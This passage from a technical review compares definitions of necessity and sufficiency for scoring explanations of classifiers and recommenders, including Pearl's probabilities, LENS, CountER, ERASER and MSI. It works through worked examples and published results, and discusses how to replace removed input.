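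Zhang and colleagues assume monotonicity and a version of exogeneity that holds for a given text. They also derive a lower bound that holds under weaker assumptions, and train their model to select words that score well on that bound. "Without the cause" is ambiguous here too, because a selection from d words has 2^d − 1 alternatives. They deselect one word at a time, keep the rest fixed, and take the geometric mean of the results, so a single word with a score of zero makes the whole score zero.

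### Sufficiency as precision, necessity as recall

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use the same names for two ordinary conditional probabilities. They start with a factor, which is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains S2", and a context, which is the distribution from which they sample inputs. Then

sufficiency = P(output | factor),

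necessity = P(factor | output).

They compare these to precision and recall. If someone used the factor to predict the output, precision would be the share of those predictions that were right, and recall would be the share of cases with that output that were correctly predicted.

Suppose the context consists of the seven versions of the film review, all equally likely. Six are positive, including all four that contain S2, so S2 has a sufficiency of 4/4 = 1 and a necessity of 4/6 ≈ 0.67. In Pearl's test on the full review, S2 was not necessary at all. The factor "contains S2 or S3" scores 1 on both measures, because the positive versions are exactly the ones that contain S2 or S3.

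The main advantage of this version is that it measures coverage. Watson and colleagues point out that Pearl's necessity is, in their terms, the sufficiency of the factor's absence for the opposite output, so neither of Pearl's definitions corresponds to recall. Their measures are also easy to estimate by sampling inputs, running the model and counting. Their algorithm, LENS, uses such samples to find the smallest factors whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. It then reports how much of the output those factors cover together.

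In a test on 100 credit applications with a sufficiency threshold of 0.9, LENS's explanations always met the threshold. Explanations from Anchors, an established method for finding rules that almost guarantee a prediction, missed it on 14% of the applications at the default setting. The comparison seems fair even though it used Watson and colleagues' own measure of sufficiency, because Anchors aims at essentially the same quantity.

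This version of necessity has a serious weakness as a test of reasons. The complaint about the plot, S1, counts against a positive label, but its necessity is 0.5 because three of the six positive versions contain it. Any factor that has no effect on the output gets a score equal to its share of the context. A high value therefore means little unless the factor is much rarer among inputs that lead to other outputs.

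Watson and colleagues reject an earlier claim that non-causal uses of the two terms are "incorrect and misleading". Such uses are legitimate in logic and everyday speech, but giving Pearl's names to different quantities makes published scores hard to compare.

### Counting changes over all explained cases

A third version drops Pearl's conditions and computes both scores over all the cases a method has explained. The necessity score is the share of cases in which removing the cited reasons changes the output, and the sufficiency score is the share in which the cited reasons alone preserve it. The evaluation of CountER, a method for explaining recommendations, uses scores of this kind under Pearl's names.

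Suppose a deterministic classifier has labelled 200 film reviews, half of which praise the acting. Someone then deletes the praise where it is present, adds it where it is absent, and runs the classifier again:

| Original review | Original label | Reviews | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With praise | Positive | 80 | 50 |
| With praise | Negative | 20 | 0 |
| Without praise | Positive | 30 | 0 |
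| Without praise | Negative | 70 | 50 |

Suppose also that an explanation method cites the praise in all 100 reviews that contain it. Given only the praise, the classifier assigns the original label to 72 of the 80 positive reviews and 2 of the 20 negative ones.

| Version | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 50/80 = 0.625 | 50/70 = 0.714 |
| Watson and colleagues | 80/110 = 0.727 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
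| All explained cases | 50/100 = 0.50 | 74/100 = 0.74 |

All of these figures are valid. Pearl's necessity is the right one for attributing a single event, as in the lawsuit or when an applicant asks whether she was refused because of her income. It covers only cases like hers, in which the factor was present and the output occurred.

The version that resembles precision and recall suits someone who wants a rule for a whole range of inputs, but its values depend on that range. If there were 1,000 reviews without praise instead of 100, and 30% of them were still positive, its necessity would fall from 0.727 to 80/380 = 0.21. Pearl's necessity would still be 0.625, since the classifier hasn't changed.

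Counting over all explained cases is useful because it tests each explanation as it was given and requires no reviews that lack the praise. If the method had explained only the 80 positive reviews, the necessity score would equal Pearl's PN, at 0.625. But the sufficiency score would be 72/80 = 0.90, while PS is 0.714, because keeping only the praise in a positive review is a different experiment from adding it to a negative review.

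## How are necessity and sufficiency scored for recommenders and classifiers?

Suppose a shop's website recommends a phone and gives its battery as the reason. If the battery really is the reason, the phone should drop off the list of recommendations when the recommender has no information about batteries, and stay on it when the recommender has only that information. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2021) turned these two checks into scores and used them to test CountER, the explanation method it introduced. The necessity score, PN, and the sufficiency score, PS, are both counted over all explained cases.

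### How CountER finds an explanation

The recommender works with aspects of a product, such as screen, battery and price, which software extracts from customer reviews. One set of numbers measures how much each user cares about each aspect, based on how often the user mentions it. Another measures how well each item performs on each aspect, based on how often and how favourably reviewers mention it. A small neural network combines the two into a score for every item, and the user sees the K items with the highest scores (K was 5 in the experiments).

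Tan and colleagues illustrate CountER with a simpler recommender that only multiplies and adds. A user weights screen, battery and price at 4, 5 and 3. Phone A's ratings are 4.5, 3 and 3, so its total is 18 + 15 + 9 = 42, the highest of any phone. Lowering its battery rating from 3 to 2.1 is enough to drop it from first place, so CountER gives the battery as the explanation. Older methods would give the screen, which contributes most to the total, even though every other phone in the example has a better screen.

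In general, CountER looks for the smallest set of reductions Δ that pushes the item below the one in place K + 1:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂ + γ‖Δ‖₀, subject to s(Δ) ≤ s_{K+1}.

The first term measures how large the reductions are, and the second counts how many aspects they affect. The constant γ sets their relative weight. s(Δ) is the item's score after the reductions, and s_{K+1} is the score of the item ranked just below the list. The explanation consists of the aspects that CountER reduces.

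A count changes in jumps, which makes this problem hard to solve by gradual adjustment. CountER therefore replaces the count with the sum of the reductions, ‖Δ‖₁, and the condition with a penalty:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂ + γ‖Δ‖₁ + λ max(0, α + s(Δ) − s_{K+1}).

The penalty is zero once the item's score is at least α below its rival's. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the item leaves the list, so CountER checks afterwards and gives no explanation for an item that is still there.

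### CountER's scores

Tan and colleagues computed the necessity score by setting the cited aspects to zero for every item in the catalogue and running the recommender again. The explanation passes if the recommended item is no longer on the list. For the sufficiency score, they set all the other aspects to zero, and the explanation passes if the item is still on the list. Each score is the share of explanations that pass. The harmonic mean, 2 × necessity × sufficiency / (necessity + sufficiency), combines them into one figure that is low if either is low.

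The comparison used reviews from Yelp and four Amazon product categories. One baseline cited aspects at random. The other two, EFM and A2CF, are earlier recommenders that cite the aspects on which the user's preferences and the item's strengths match best. These are the results when explanations could cite several aspects, with necessity first and sufficiency second, in per cent:

| Dataset | Random | EFM | A2CF | CountER |
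|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 2.2 / 4.9 | 29.7 / 84.7 | 59.5 / 81.7 | 97.1 / 96.2 |
| Cell phones | 6.3 / 10.1 | 52.7 / 88.0 | 56.5 / 81.0 | 99.5 / 98.5 |
| Kindle Store | 5.8 / 7.8 | 51.7 / 96.4 | 52.5 / 87.6 | 64.0 / 79.2 |
| CDs and vinyl | 3.2 / 7.7 | 47.7 / 87.4 | 49.1 / 91.5 | 80.9 / 88.6 |
| Yelp | 13.8 / 12.9 | 16.8 / 81.7 | 41.4 / 98.3 | 99.9 / 94.1 |

Randomly chosen aspects rarely pass, so chance can't explain the other results. CountER has the highest harmonic mean on every dataset, although its lead on the Kindle Store is small (70.8% against 67.3% for EFM).

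EFM and A2CF score much higher on sufficiency than on necessity. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because both cite the item's strong points. An item ranks well when only its strong points count, but it may have enough other strengths to stay on the recommendation list without them.

### Is the comparison fair?

CountER has an obvious advantage on necessity because it searches for aspects whose loss would drop the item from the recommendation list, and the necessity score tests almost the same thing. The search makes only one item worse on those aspects, while the test removes them from every item.

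Suppose Phone A's closest rival has a total of 37.6 and the same battery rating of 3. Lowering only Phone A's battery rating to 2.1 takes 4.5 points off its total and puts it behind the rival. Setting both phones' battery ratings to zero takes 15 points off each, so Phone A stays ahead. CountER's search would therefore accept the battery as an explanation, but the battery would fail the necessity test. Something like this may have happened on the Kindle Store, where CountER found an explanation for every item but only 64% of the explanations passed.

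CountER's necessity scores therefore mainly confirm that its search works. Its sufficiency scores are more independent evidence, because the search doesn't test whether the cited aspects are enough by themselves. CountER beats both EFM and A2CF on sufficiency in only two of the five datasets.

The recommenders may also differ. Tan and colleagues excluded a fourth method, MTER, from these tests because its overall ratings don't come directly from the aspects. This suggests that each baseline explained its own recommender. If so, the table compares recommenders as well as explanations.

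A more serious problem is that the scores cover only items for which CountER found an explanation. The share of items with an explanation, which Tan and colleagues call fidelity, ranged from 41.52% to 100% depending on the dataset and settings. The next table gives the harmonic mean for single-aspect explanations when every unexplained item counts as failing both tests. It assumes that A2CF always has an aspect to cite.

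| Dataset | Items CountER explained | CountER, explained items | CountER, all items | A2CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 70.5% | 66.8% | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Cell phones | 74.3% | 68.3% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Kindle Store | 94.8% | 37.6% | 35.6% | 36.9% |
| CDs and vinyl | 75.8% | 52.0% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Yelp | 62.5% | 58.6% | 36.7% | 29.8% |

CountER's lead over A2CF disappears on two datasets and shrinks to less than a percentage point on two more. When explanations can include several aspects, CountER explains between 86% and 100% of items and stays ahead of A2CF on every dataset.

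Leaving out items that have no explanation lets a method improve its score by explaining only the easy cases. Counting them as failures prevents this, but it penalizes a missing explanation as much as a false one, even though a false one is worse. In one variant, CountER could cite only aspects that the user had mentioned in earlier reviews. On CDs and vinyl, this restriction raised the single-aspect necessity score among explained items from 49.6% to 75.2%, but it lowered the share of items explained from 75.8% to 41.5%. With unexplained items counted as failures, the score fell from 37.6% to 31.2%.

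### Sentences from court cases

Pawar and colleagues adapted CountER's tests to a classifier called AoS (Attention-over-Sentences), which reads the facts of a court case and predicts which statutes apply. For each statute, AoS has three "attention heads", each of which gives every sentence a weight. The explanation consists of each head's highest-weighted sentence, so it has one to three sentences. In one case, AoS predicted the Indian law on theft from a building, and the explanation was the sentence in which the complainant finds his storeroom open and his machinery gone.

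Some of the case texts named the relevant statute outright. A sentence containing the answer could pass both tests without giving any reason, so Pawar and colleagues masked all numbers in the texts. They then ran AoS without the cited sentences, and again on those sentences alone:

| Dataset | Predictions | Changed without the cited sentences | Preserved by the cited sentences alone |
|---|---|---|---|
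| ILSI (Indian courts) | 59,087 | 25,429 (0.430) | 41,900 (0.709) |
| ECtHR_B (European Court of Human Rights) | 1,657 | 202 (0.122) | 1,495 (0.902) |

These figures include wrong predictions, which is right for a test of faithfulness. On ILSI, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

Pawar and colleagues suggest that necessity was so low for the European cases because the texts are longer and repeat themselves. Length is unlikely to be the main reason, since the European cases average 72 sentences and the Indian ones 57. Repetition is more plausible, because the weights from each AoS head must add up to 1, so deleting one sentence raises the weights of the others. If a sentence with a weight of 0.6 is deleted, two others with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If the sentence now weighted 0.75 makes the same point as the deleted one, the prediction probably won't change.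 Deleting the repetitions as well would test this idea, but they don't report such a test.

The study also doesn't report how often randomly chosen sentences preserve the prediction, which is needed to interpret the high sufficiency score. The European dataset has only ten possible articles, and training penalised AoS three times as heavily for missing a relevant statute as for predicting an irrelevant one. AoS might therefore predict some common articles from almost any sentence.

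The same study had two language models judge whether statutes applied and explain their answers in a sentence or two. Deletion doesn't work for explanations in the model's own words, so the paper's co-authors rated samples of them on a scale from 0 to 2. Average scores ranged from 1.71 to 1.95. These ratings measure plausibility and cover only correct answers.

### How many explanations pass both tests?

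An explanation that passes both tests is better than one that passes only one, but separate averages don't show how many explanations pass both. On ILSI, 25,429 of 59,087 explanations passed the necessity test and 41,900 passed the sufficiency test. The number that passed both is therefore at least 25,429 + 41,900 − 59,087 = 8,242 (13.9%) and at most 25,429 (43.0%). For the European cases, the range is 2.4% to 12.2%.

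The harmonic mean doesn't solve this problem. For ILSI it is 0.536, higher than the largest possible share that passed both tests. The harmonic mean is never lower than that share, because the share is at most the smaller of the two scores and the harmonic mean is at least the smaller score.

The remedy is to count the explanations that pass both tests, which requires no further testing because both results are already available for each explanation. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining classifiers of time series such as heart recordings, defines its PNS this way. However, it defines PN as the share of explanations passing the sufficiency test that also pass the necessity test, which gives Pearl's term yet another meaning. By that definition, PN for ILSI could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.61.

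### Redundant reasons

An explanation can fail the necessity test because the input contains another good reason. The film review has one complaint (S1) and two positive sentences, one about the acting (S2) and one about watching the film again (S3). The full text scores 0.92, and the label is positive at 0.5 or above.

| Cited sentences | Probability without them | Probability from them alone | Necessity test | Sufficiency test |
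|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.97 | 0.10 | Fail | Fail |
| S2 | 0.81 | 0.94 | Fail | Pass |
| S3 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Fail | Pass |
| S2 + S3 | 0.10 | 0.97 | Pass | Pass |

S2 and S3 are each sufficient alone, so neither is necessary, as with Pearl's two riflemen. Only an explanation that cites S2 and S3 together passes both the sufficiency test and the necessity test.

S1 and S2 both fail the necessity test, the complaint because it counts against the label and the praise because other text in the input also supports the label. A low average necessity score, like the one for the European court cases, could therefore mean that the explanations cite irrelevant material or that the inputs contain many good reasons for the label.

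### Label flips and probability differences

A finer measure can separate S1 from S2. Researchers who work on text often compare probabilities instead of labels, as Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, note. The best-known scores of this kind come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for highlight explanations:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlight),

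sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlight alone).

Each p is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers that probability substantially, and low sufficiency, because the probability drops little when the model sees only the highlight. A low sufficiency score is easy to misread as bad, since higher is better for sufficiency scores based on labels.

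For S2, comprehensiveness is the same drop of 0.11 as before, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.94 = −0.02. The negative value means the classifier is slightly more confident when it sees only the praise, without the complaint. S1 gets −0.05 for comprehensiveness and 0.82 for sufficiency, both bad. S3 gets 0.06 and 0.02, a little worse than S2, although the two had identical results on the label tests.

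Probability differences ignore the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label but scores only 0.02, while a fall from 0.92 to 0.55 scores 0.37 and leaves the label unchanged. Label flips are better for explaining a refused loan application, because the applicant probably wants to know what would have changed the decision. I prefer probability differences for comparing two highlights from the same text.

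Redundancy also affects these scores. Deleting S2 alone gives a comprehensiveness score of only 0.11, and deleting S3 alone gives 0.06, but deleting both gives 0.82.

### Changing one feature, or everything else

Mothilal and colleagues scored single features in tables of personal and financial data. They used software to search for counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that lead to a different prediction, rather than deleting features. A feature's necessity is the share of the requested examples that the software can find by changing only that feature. Its sufficiency is how much the software's success rate drops when that feature must stay fixed, compared with when every feature may change. If the rate doesn't drop, fixing the feature did nothing to preserve the prediction, and its sufficiency is zero.

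These scores were applied to the three features that LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, ranked highest for 200 test cases from each of three datasets. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, the top three all had a necessity below 50%, and often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three changed the model's prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on German-Credit and Adult-Income.

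These results show that a high rank doesn't make a feature decisive, but the tests are hard to pass. The necessity test compares one feature with 17 others that can all change together. The sufficiency test is also stricter than CountER's, which blanks out the other aspects. Here the software can give the other features whatever values would overturn the prediction, and few single reasons could be sufficient under that condition. In the film review, this would be like keeping "The acting is superb" and rewriting everything else as harshly as possible.

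The scores also depend on how many different counterfactuals the software has to find. On LendingClub, a dataset of loans, the dominant feature is a loan grade with seven levels. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced one counterfactual, but necessity fell quickly when the researchers asked for more. Part of that fall is unavoidable because a grade has only six other levels. If they request eight counterfactuals, changing the grade alone can supply at most six, which caps its necessity at 75%. Sufficiency instead rises whenever the software fails to find counterfactuals that exist. One of the two search methods struggled to find several different ones on LendingClub, which raised its sufficiency scores.

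### Citing everything

The easiest way to pass both of CountER's tests would be to cite the whole input. Keeping every aspect changes nothing, so the item stays on the list and sufficiency is perfect. Removing every aspect gives all items the same score. If the recommender breaks ties at random, one of Yelp's 20,181 businesses has almost no chance of staying in the top five, so necessity is nearly perfect as well. The same trick works for a classifier whenever a blank input gets a different label. (The next section deals with how models respond to blank and other unnatural inputs.)

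Smaller increases in explanation size also raise both scores. When Tan and colleagues let EFM's explanations cite several aspects instead of one on the Kindle Store data, the necessity score rose from 6.0% to 51.7% and the sufficiency score from 73.8% to 96.4%. The two sets of items weren't identical, but size probably accounts for much of the gain.

One solution is to compare explanations of equal size. CountER chooses the number of aspects itself, 2.79 on average when several are allowed, and Tan and colleagues had the baselines cite the same number. Another is to subtract a penalty for size, as *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) does for images. In the paper's example, two explanations of the same picture of a digit both contain enough for the model to recognise the digit, but one also highlights areas the model clearly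 didn't need. Standard tests, which add or delete pixels in order of importance, give the two nearly identical scores.

Their own score, MSI, starts with a heatmap that gives each pixel an importance between 0 and 1, and a threshold that decides which pixels count as highlighted. Then

MSI = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] − size.

A is the model's accuracy on the highlighted pixels alone, and B is its accuracy on the remaining pixels alone. C is its average accuracy as the threshold rises to 1, with only the pixels above it visible. D is its average accuracy as the highlighted pixels, the only ones visible at the start, disappear in order from most to least important. Size is the highlighted share of the image.

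The film review can serve as an example, with words in place of pixels. If "positive" is the correct label, the classifier calls an empty text negative, and all cited words have an importance of 1, then C equals A and D is zero.

| Cited | A | B | C | D | Size | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/12 | 0.17 |
| S2 + S3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9/12 | 0.25 |
| Whole review | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12/12 | 0 |

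Citing the whole review no longer raises the score. S2 also gets some credit despite its backup, because D ignores everything outside the highlight. Singh and colleagues intended this. They object that ordinary deletion tests give a poor score to a heatmap that marks one of several valid regions, since the model can still use the others.

However, the weight given to size relative to accuracy is arbitrary. If the size penalty counted double, S2 would score −0.17 and S2 + S3 would score −0.50, reversing their order. Singh and colleagues also recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI, so scores are comparable only if every method uses the same threshold.

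They also trained an explanation method, LAX, on an approximation of this score, which raises the same doubt as CountER's necessity results. LAX had the highest MSI on all three image datasets, but for different reasons. On photographs of birds, LAX scored 0.18 and the established method Grad-CAM scored −0.02. Both highlighted about 26% of the image, so size can't explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, LAX scored 0.01 against −0.23 for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM was slightly ahead before the penalty for size (0.37 against 0.35). LAX scored higher there only because it highlighted 34% of the image, while Grad-CAM highlighted 60%.

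### Sufficient but unnecessary

A size penalty removes surplus material, but it doesn't help choose between two small explanations that are both sufficient. Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that detects heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart. A heart attack can raise one segment of the signal in some leads and lower it in the opposite ones. Either pattern alone may be enough for the model to predict a heart attack. But if the model relies mainly on the raised segment, masking that segment changes the prediction, while masking the lowered one doesn't.

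For both statements to be true, the rest of the recording must count against a heart attack. The lowered segment alone is then enough for the model to predict one, but not when the model also sees the rest. Because the two tests differ in what surrounds the cited part, the result of one can't be used in place of the other.

Ma and colleagues' method, TimePNS, first learns a small mask that preserves the prediction. It then estimates which underlying factors would lower the model's confidence if they changed, and adjusts the mask to favour them. In their example, TimePNS and two older methods, TimeX and TimeX++, each marked half of one recording from an epilepsy dataset, and all three selections preserved the prediction well. Removing the half that TimeX had marked lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS.

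A broader comparison gave a result similar to that single example. Ma and colleagues had each method mark a quarter of the recording, so neither could gain by marking more points. They then replaced only the points on which TimePNS and an older method disagreed. In five of six comparisons, the points that only TimePNS had marked affected the prediction more than those that only the older method had marked.

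The 0.001 drop for TimeX doesn't prove that the model ignored the marked half. As with S2 in the film review, the other half may have contained a backup. Removing the possible backup first can show whether the model uses the marked half. With S3 already removed, deleting S2 lowers the film review's probability from 0.86 to 0.10, so the classifier does respond to the praise of the acting. A complete check of three sentences takes only seven runs, but a court case of 70 sentences has more than 10²¹ combinations, so in practice researchers can try only a few of them.

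## What should take the place of the input that is removed?

The tests in the last section remove part of the input and run the model again. Most models have never been trained on inputs with parts missing. A classifier trained on whole sentences may respond oddly to "The is superb", and a recommender trained on real ratings may respond oddly to a battery rating of zero. If the output changes, the cause could be the loss of information the model relied on or the unfamiliar form of the altered input. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, because the altered input lies outside the distribution of the training data.

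### Why strange inputs are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual form of this objection too weak. With a single trained model, there is no doubt that the output changed because somebody altered the input. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been normal means asking about a different model trained on different data.

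Their own objection is that a score may not reflect what the model learned from its data, as people expect it to. If the data contained no masked inputs, the model's response to them depends heavily on its random starting weights and other training settings.

In one example, someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking a word replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text, so every masked input is identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "superb" scores 0.95 and the placeholder scores 0.90. The importance of "superb", measured as the drop in score when it is masked, is then 0.05. A second copy, trained on the same words from a different random start, might also score "superb" at 0.95 but score the placeholder at 0.30. That would raise the importance to 0.65, even though both copies learned the same thing about "superb".

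### Which replacement disturbs a model least?

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. They took a smaller drop to mean that the input was less strange to the model.

They compared five ways of removing the same tokens. The simplest was to cut them out and close the gap. The second replaced each token with a mask token, and the third used a vector of zeros instead. The fourth left the tokens in place but blocked the model's attention layers from using them. The last averaged the model's predictions over words that a language model suggested for the gaps.

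Mask tokens and blocked attention worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 percentage points of accuracy. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens, and the averaging method was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

Accuracy is a doubtful measure of strangeness for that last method. If a language model fills the gap in "The acting is ___" with "poor", the sentence is normal, but its correct label may have changed. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the change in meaning. The comparison is fairer among the other four methods because they add no words.

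Their remedy is to train the model on masked inputs so that it is used to them. Each training example appears twice with the same label, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

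It also changed the scores of explanations. These are sufficiency scores on the sentence pairs, in percentage points of lost probability, so lower is better:

| Source of the highlight | Ordinary model | Model also trained on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors clearly beat LIME on the ordinary models but clearly lost to it on the others. Random search tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. On the ordinary models, it found fragments that made the model slightly more confident in its prediction than the full text did. Hase and colleagues argue that such fragments are easier to find when inputs are strange, because strange inputs more easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. A good score on an ordinary model may therefore be weak evidence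 of why the model made its prediction.

The remedy doubles the number of training inputs, and people who can only query somebody else's model can't use it. Retraining an existing model also produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original. Hase and colleagues don't claim that the remedy completely removes the influence of the random start.

### Six replacements, six questions

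The earlier film review, which scores 0.92 when nothing is removed, shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Only the deletion figure comes from the earlier table; the others are made up here.

| What replaces "The acting is superb" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.81 |
| Four mask tokens | 0.66 |
| "The film has actors" (neutral) | 0.80 |
| "The acting is wooden" (contrasting) | 0.30 |
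| Sentences from other reviews (sampled) | 0.72 on average |
| "The acting is great" (language model) | 0.91 |

The measured effect of the praise ranges from 0.01 to 0.62, and only the contrasting sentence lowers the score below 0.5 and changes the label.

Deleting part of a review tests what would happen if the reviewer had not written it. This assumes that the shorter text is still a normal input, which is reasonable when we delete a whole sentence, since plenty of reviews have two sentences, but much less so when we delete single words.

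Replacing words with a mask token tests what the model would predict if the words were there but unreadable. This assumes that the model treats the token as missing information. BERT learned to do so in its initial training, when it had to guess hidden words. But Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that later training on complete texts for a specific task can change how it responds to the token. Many other models have no mask token.

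Replacing part of the input with a neutral value tests what would happen if that part counted neither for nor against the output. This requires knowing which value is neutral. On a loan application, an income of zero counts heavily against the applicant, and even an average income may favour one decision. CountER's test sets an aspect to zero for every product. This is neutral in a recommender that only adds up points, because no product gains an advantage over another, but a neural network may respond to the zeros in other ways.

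A contrasting value tests what would happen if the facts were different in a particular way. This suits someone who wants to know what to change, but the replacement brings in evidence of its own. "The acting is wooden" removes praise and adds a complaint, so the fall to 0.30 measures both. The necessity score of Mothilal and colleagues goes further, because their software may try any value of the feature in search of one that changes the prediction. (The next section covers a 2026 test of language models that compares contrasting, blank and similar values.)

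Sampling from data replaces the removed part of the input with values from other cases and measures how often the output stays the same. It requires a dataset that represents those cases and a rule for drawing from it.

The most natural replacement for removed words is other text that could plausibly have stood there, which a language model can generate. This works only if the model doesn't put back what the researcher took out. If the researcher removes praise and the model fills the gap with more praise, as in "The acting is great," the sentence is fluent but hides almost all of the praise's effect.

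### Generated replacements for hate speech

Balkır and colleagues found a problem with using BERT to replace removed words. BERT restores the hidden word about half the time, so predictable words get low importance even if the classifier relies on them. They instead used a version of GPT-2 that fills each gap with one to seven tokens, and trained it only on text that people had labelled neutral.

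The restriction to neutral text solves another problem. Suppose someone keeps the word "women" from a hateful sentence and asks a general language model to write the rest. The model may write something hateful, because the word often appears in hateful posts. The classifier would then correctly flag the new sentence, and "women" would look sufficient even though the new words made the sentence hateful.

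To measure a word's necessity, the method replaces random groups of words that include it and measures how often the label changes. To measure sufficiency, it keeps the word, replaces random groups of the others, and measures how often the prediction stays hateful, compared with a baseline. If a text has n words and the method replaces k of them, that replacement is weighted in proportion to 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency, so that the words responsible share the credit equally. The method made about 100 replacements per word on average.

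In "I hate women", a good detector should treat "women" as necessary, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should not treat the word as sufficient, since most sentences about women are harmless. Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers, some to detect hate speech and some to detect abuse in general, and scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful test sentences. They compared the scores with the classifiers' mistakes on neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups:

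| Classifier and group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta-hate, women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta-hate, Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta-abuse, Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson-abuse, Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen-abuse, Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

Across all 12 combinations of classifier and group, the share of harmless sentences flagged has a correlation of 0.95 with sufficiency and 0.76 with SHAP's importance scores. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in Founta-abuse (0.39) and Davidson-abuse (0.37), although one classifier flagged harmless mentions more than three times as often as the other. Twelve related combinations are a small sample, but the sufficiency scores did reflect the classifiers' errors on sentences that were not used to calculate those scores.

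Low necessity scores indicated a different fault, which was flagging insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower. Founta-abuse had the lowest average necessity for the two groups and flagged 37% of these insults, while Vidgen-hate, with necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none.

The generated text varied in quality and tended to get worse as the number of gaps rose. This matters most for sufficiency, whose formula gives the largest weight to texts with the fewest original words left. Anyone can at least read the replacements and judge whether they make sense.

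### Where the samples come from

Researchers who sample replacements have to decide which cases count as alternatives, and their choice can change an input's necessity score even when the rule being explained stays the same. Suppose a lender approves an application if income plus savings, in thousands, exceeds 100. It approves an applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 40. If researchers draw replacement incomes evenly from 65 to 75, the lender always approves her, so the necessity of her income is 0. If they draw them evenly from 20 to 120, the lender refuses her whenever the income is 60 or less, so its necessity is 0.40.

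The replacements come from a reference distribution, which Watson and colleagues allow to be marginal, conditional or interventional. A marginal distribution supplies values without regard to the parts of the input that stay fixed, so it can give a 19-year-old 30 years of work experience. A conditional distribution draws only from cases that match the fixed parts, which keeps the combinations realistic but may bring back the removed information through correlated features. An interventional distribution follows a causal model of how the other features would respond if someone set the fixed ones, so it requires knowing the causal relationships.

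*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency relative to a reference distribution. A set of features is ε-sufficient if the average output stays within ε of the original when those features are fixed and the others are drawn from the distribution. The set is ε-super-sufficient if the average stays within ε no matter which other features are also fixed.

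The film review illustrates the difference, with deletion in place of sampling and ε set at 0.1. The wish to watch the film again (S3) scores 0.90 alone, close to the original 0.92, so it is sufficient. Adding the complaint about the plot (S1) lowers the score to 0.81, which is 0.11 away, so S3 is not super-sufficient. The praise of the acting (S2) is, because every version that contains it scores between 0.86 and 0.97. (A later section covers SCSuff, whose developers prove that sufficiency depends on the distribution of inputs.)

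*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) resamples real records, favoring those that resemble the cases in Pearl's definitions of necessity and sufficiency. For necessity, part of a record's weight is exp(−d²/2b²), where d is the distance between its cited features and those of the explained case. This factor is 0.61 for a record at distance b and 0.01 for one at distance 3b, so a smaller b makes the test more local.

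In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) varied the neighbourhood, the set of similar cases that an explanation method uses. They trained classifiers on three medical datasets and compared each method's ranking of the features with rankings by necessity and by sufficiency. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which uses the same scale as Spearman's.

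SHAP agreed better with the necessity and sufficiency rankings when all the neighbouring cases had the opposite prediction than when they all had the same one. On heart disease, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.61 for necessity and from 0.21 to 0.62 for sufficiency. On cervical cancer, it rose from 0.37 to 0.45 for necessity and from 0.17 to 0.44 for sufficiency. LIME, which needs neighbours with both predictions, did best with equal numbers of each.

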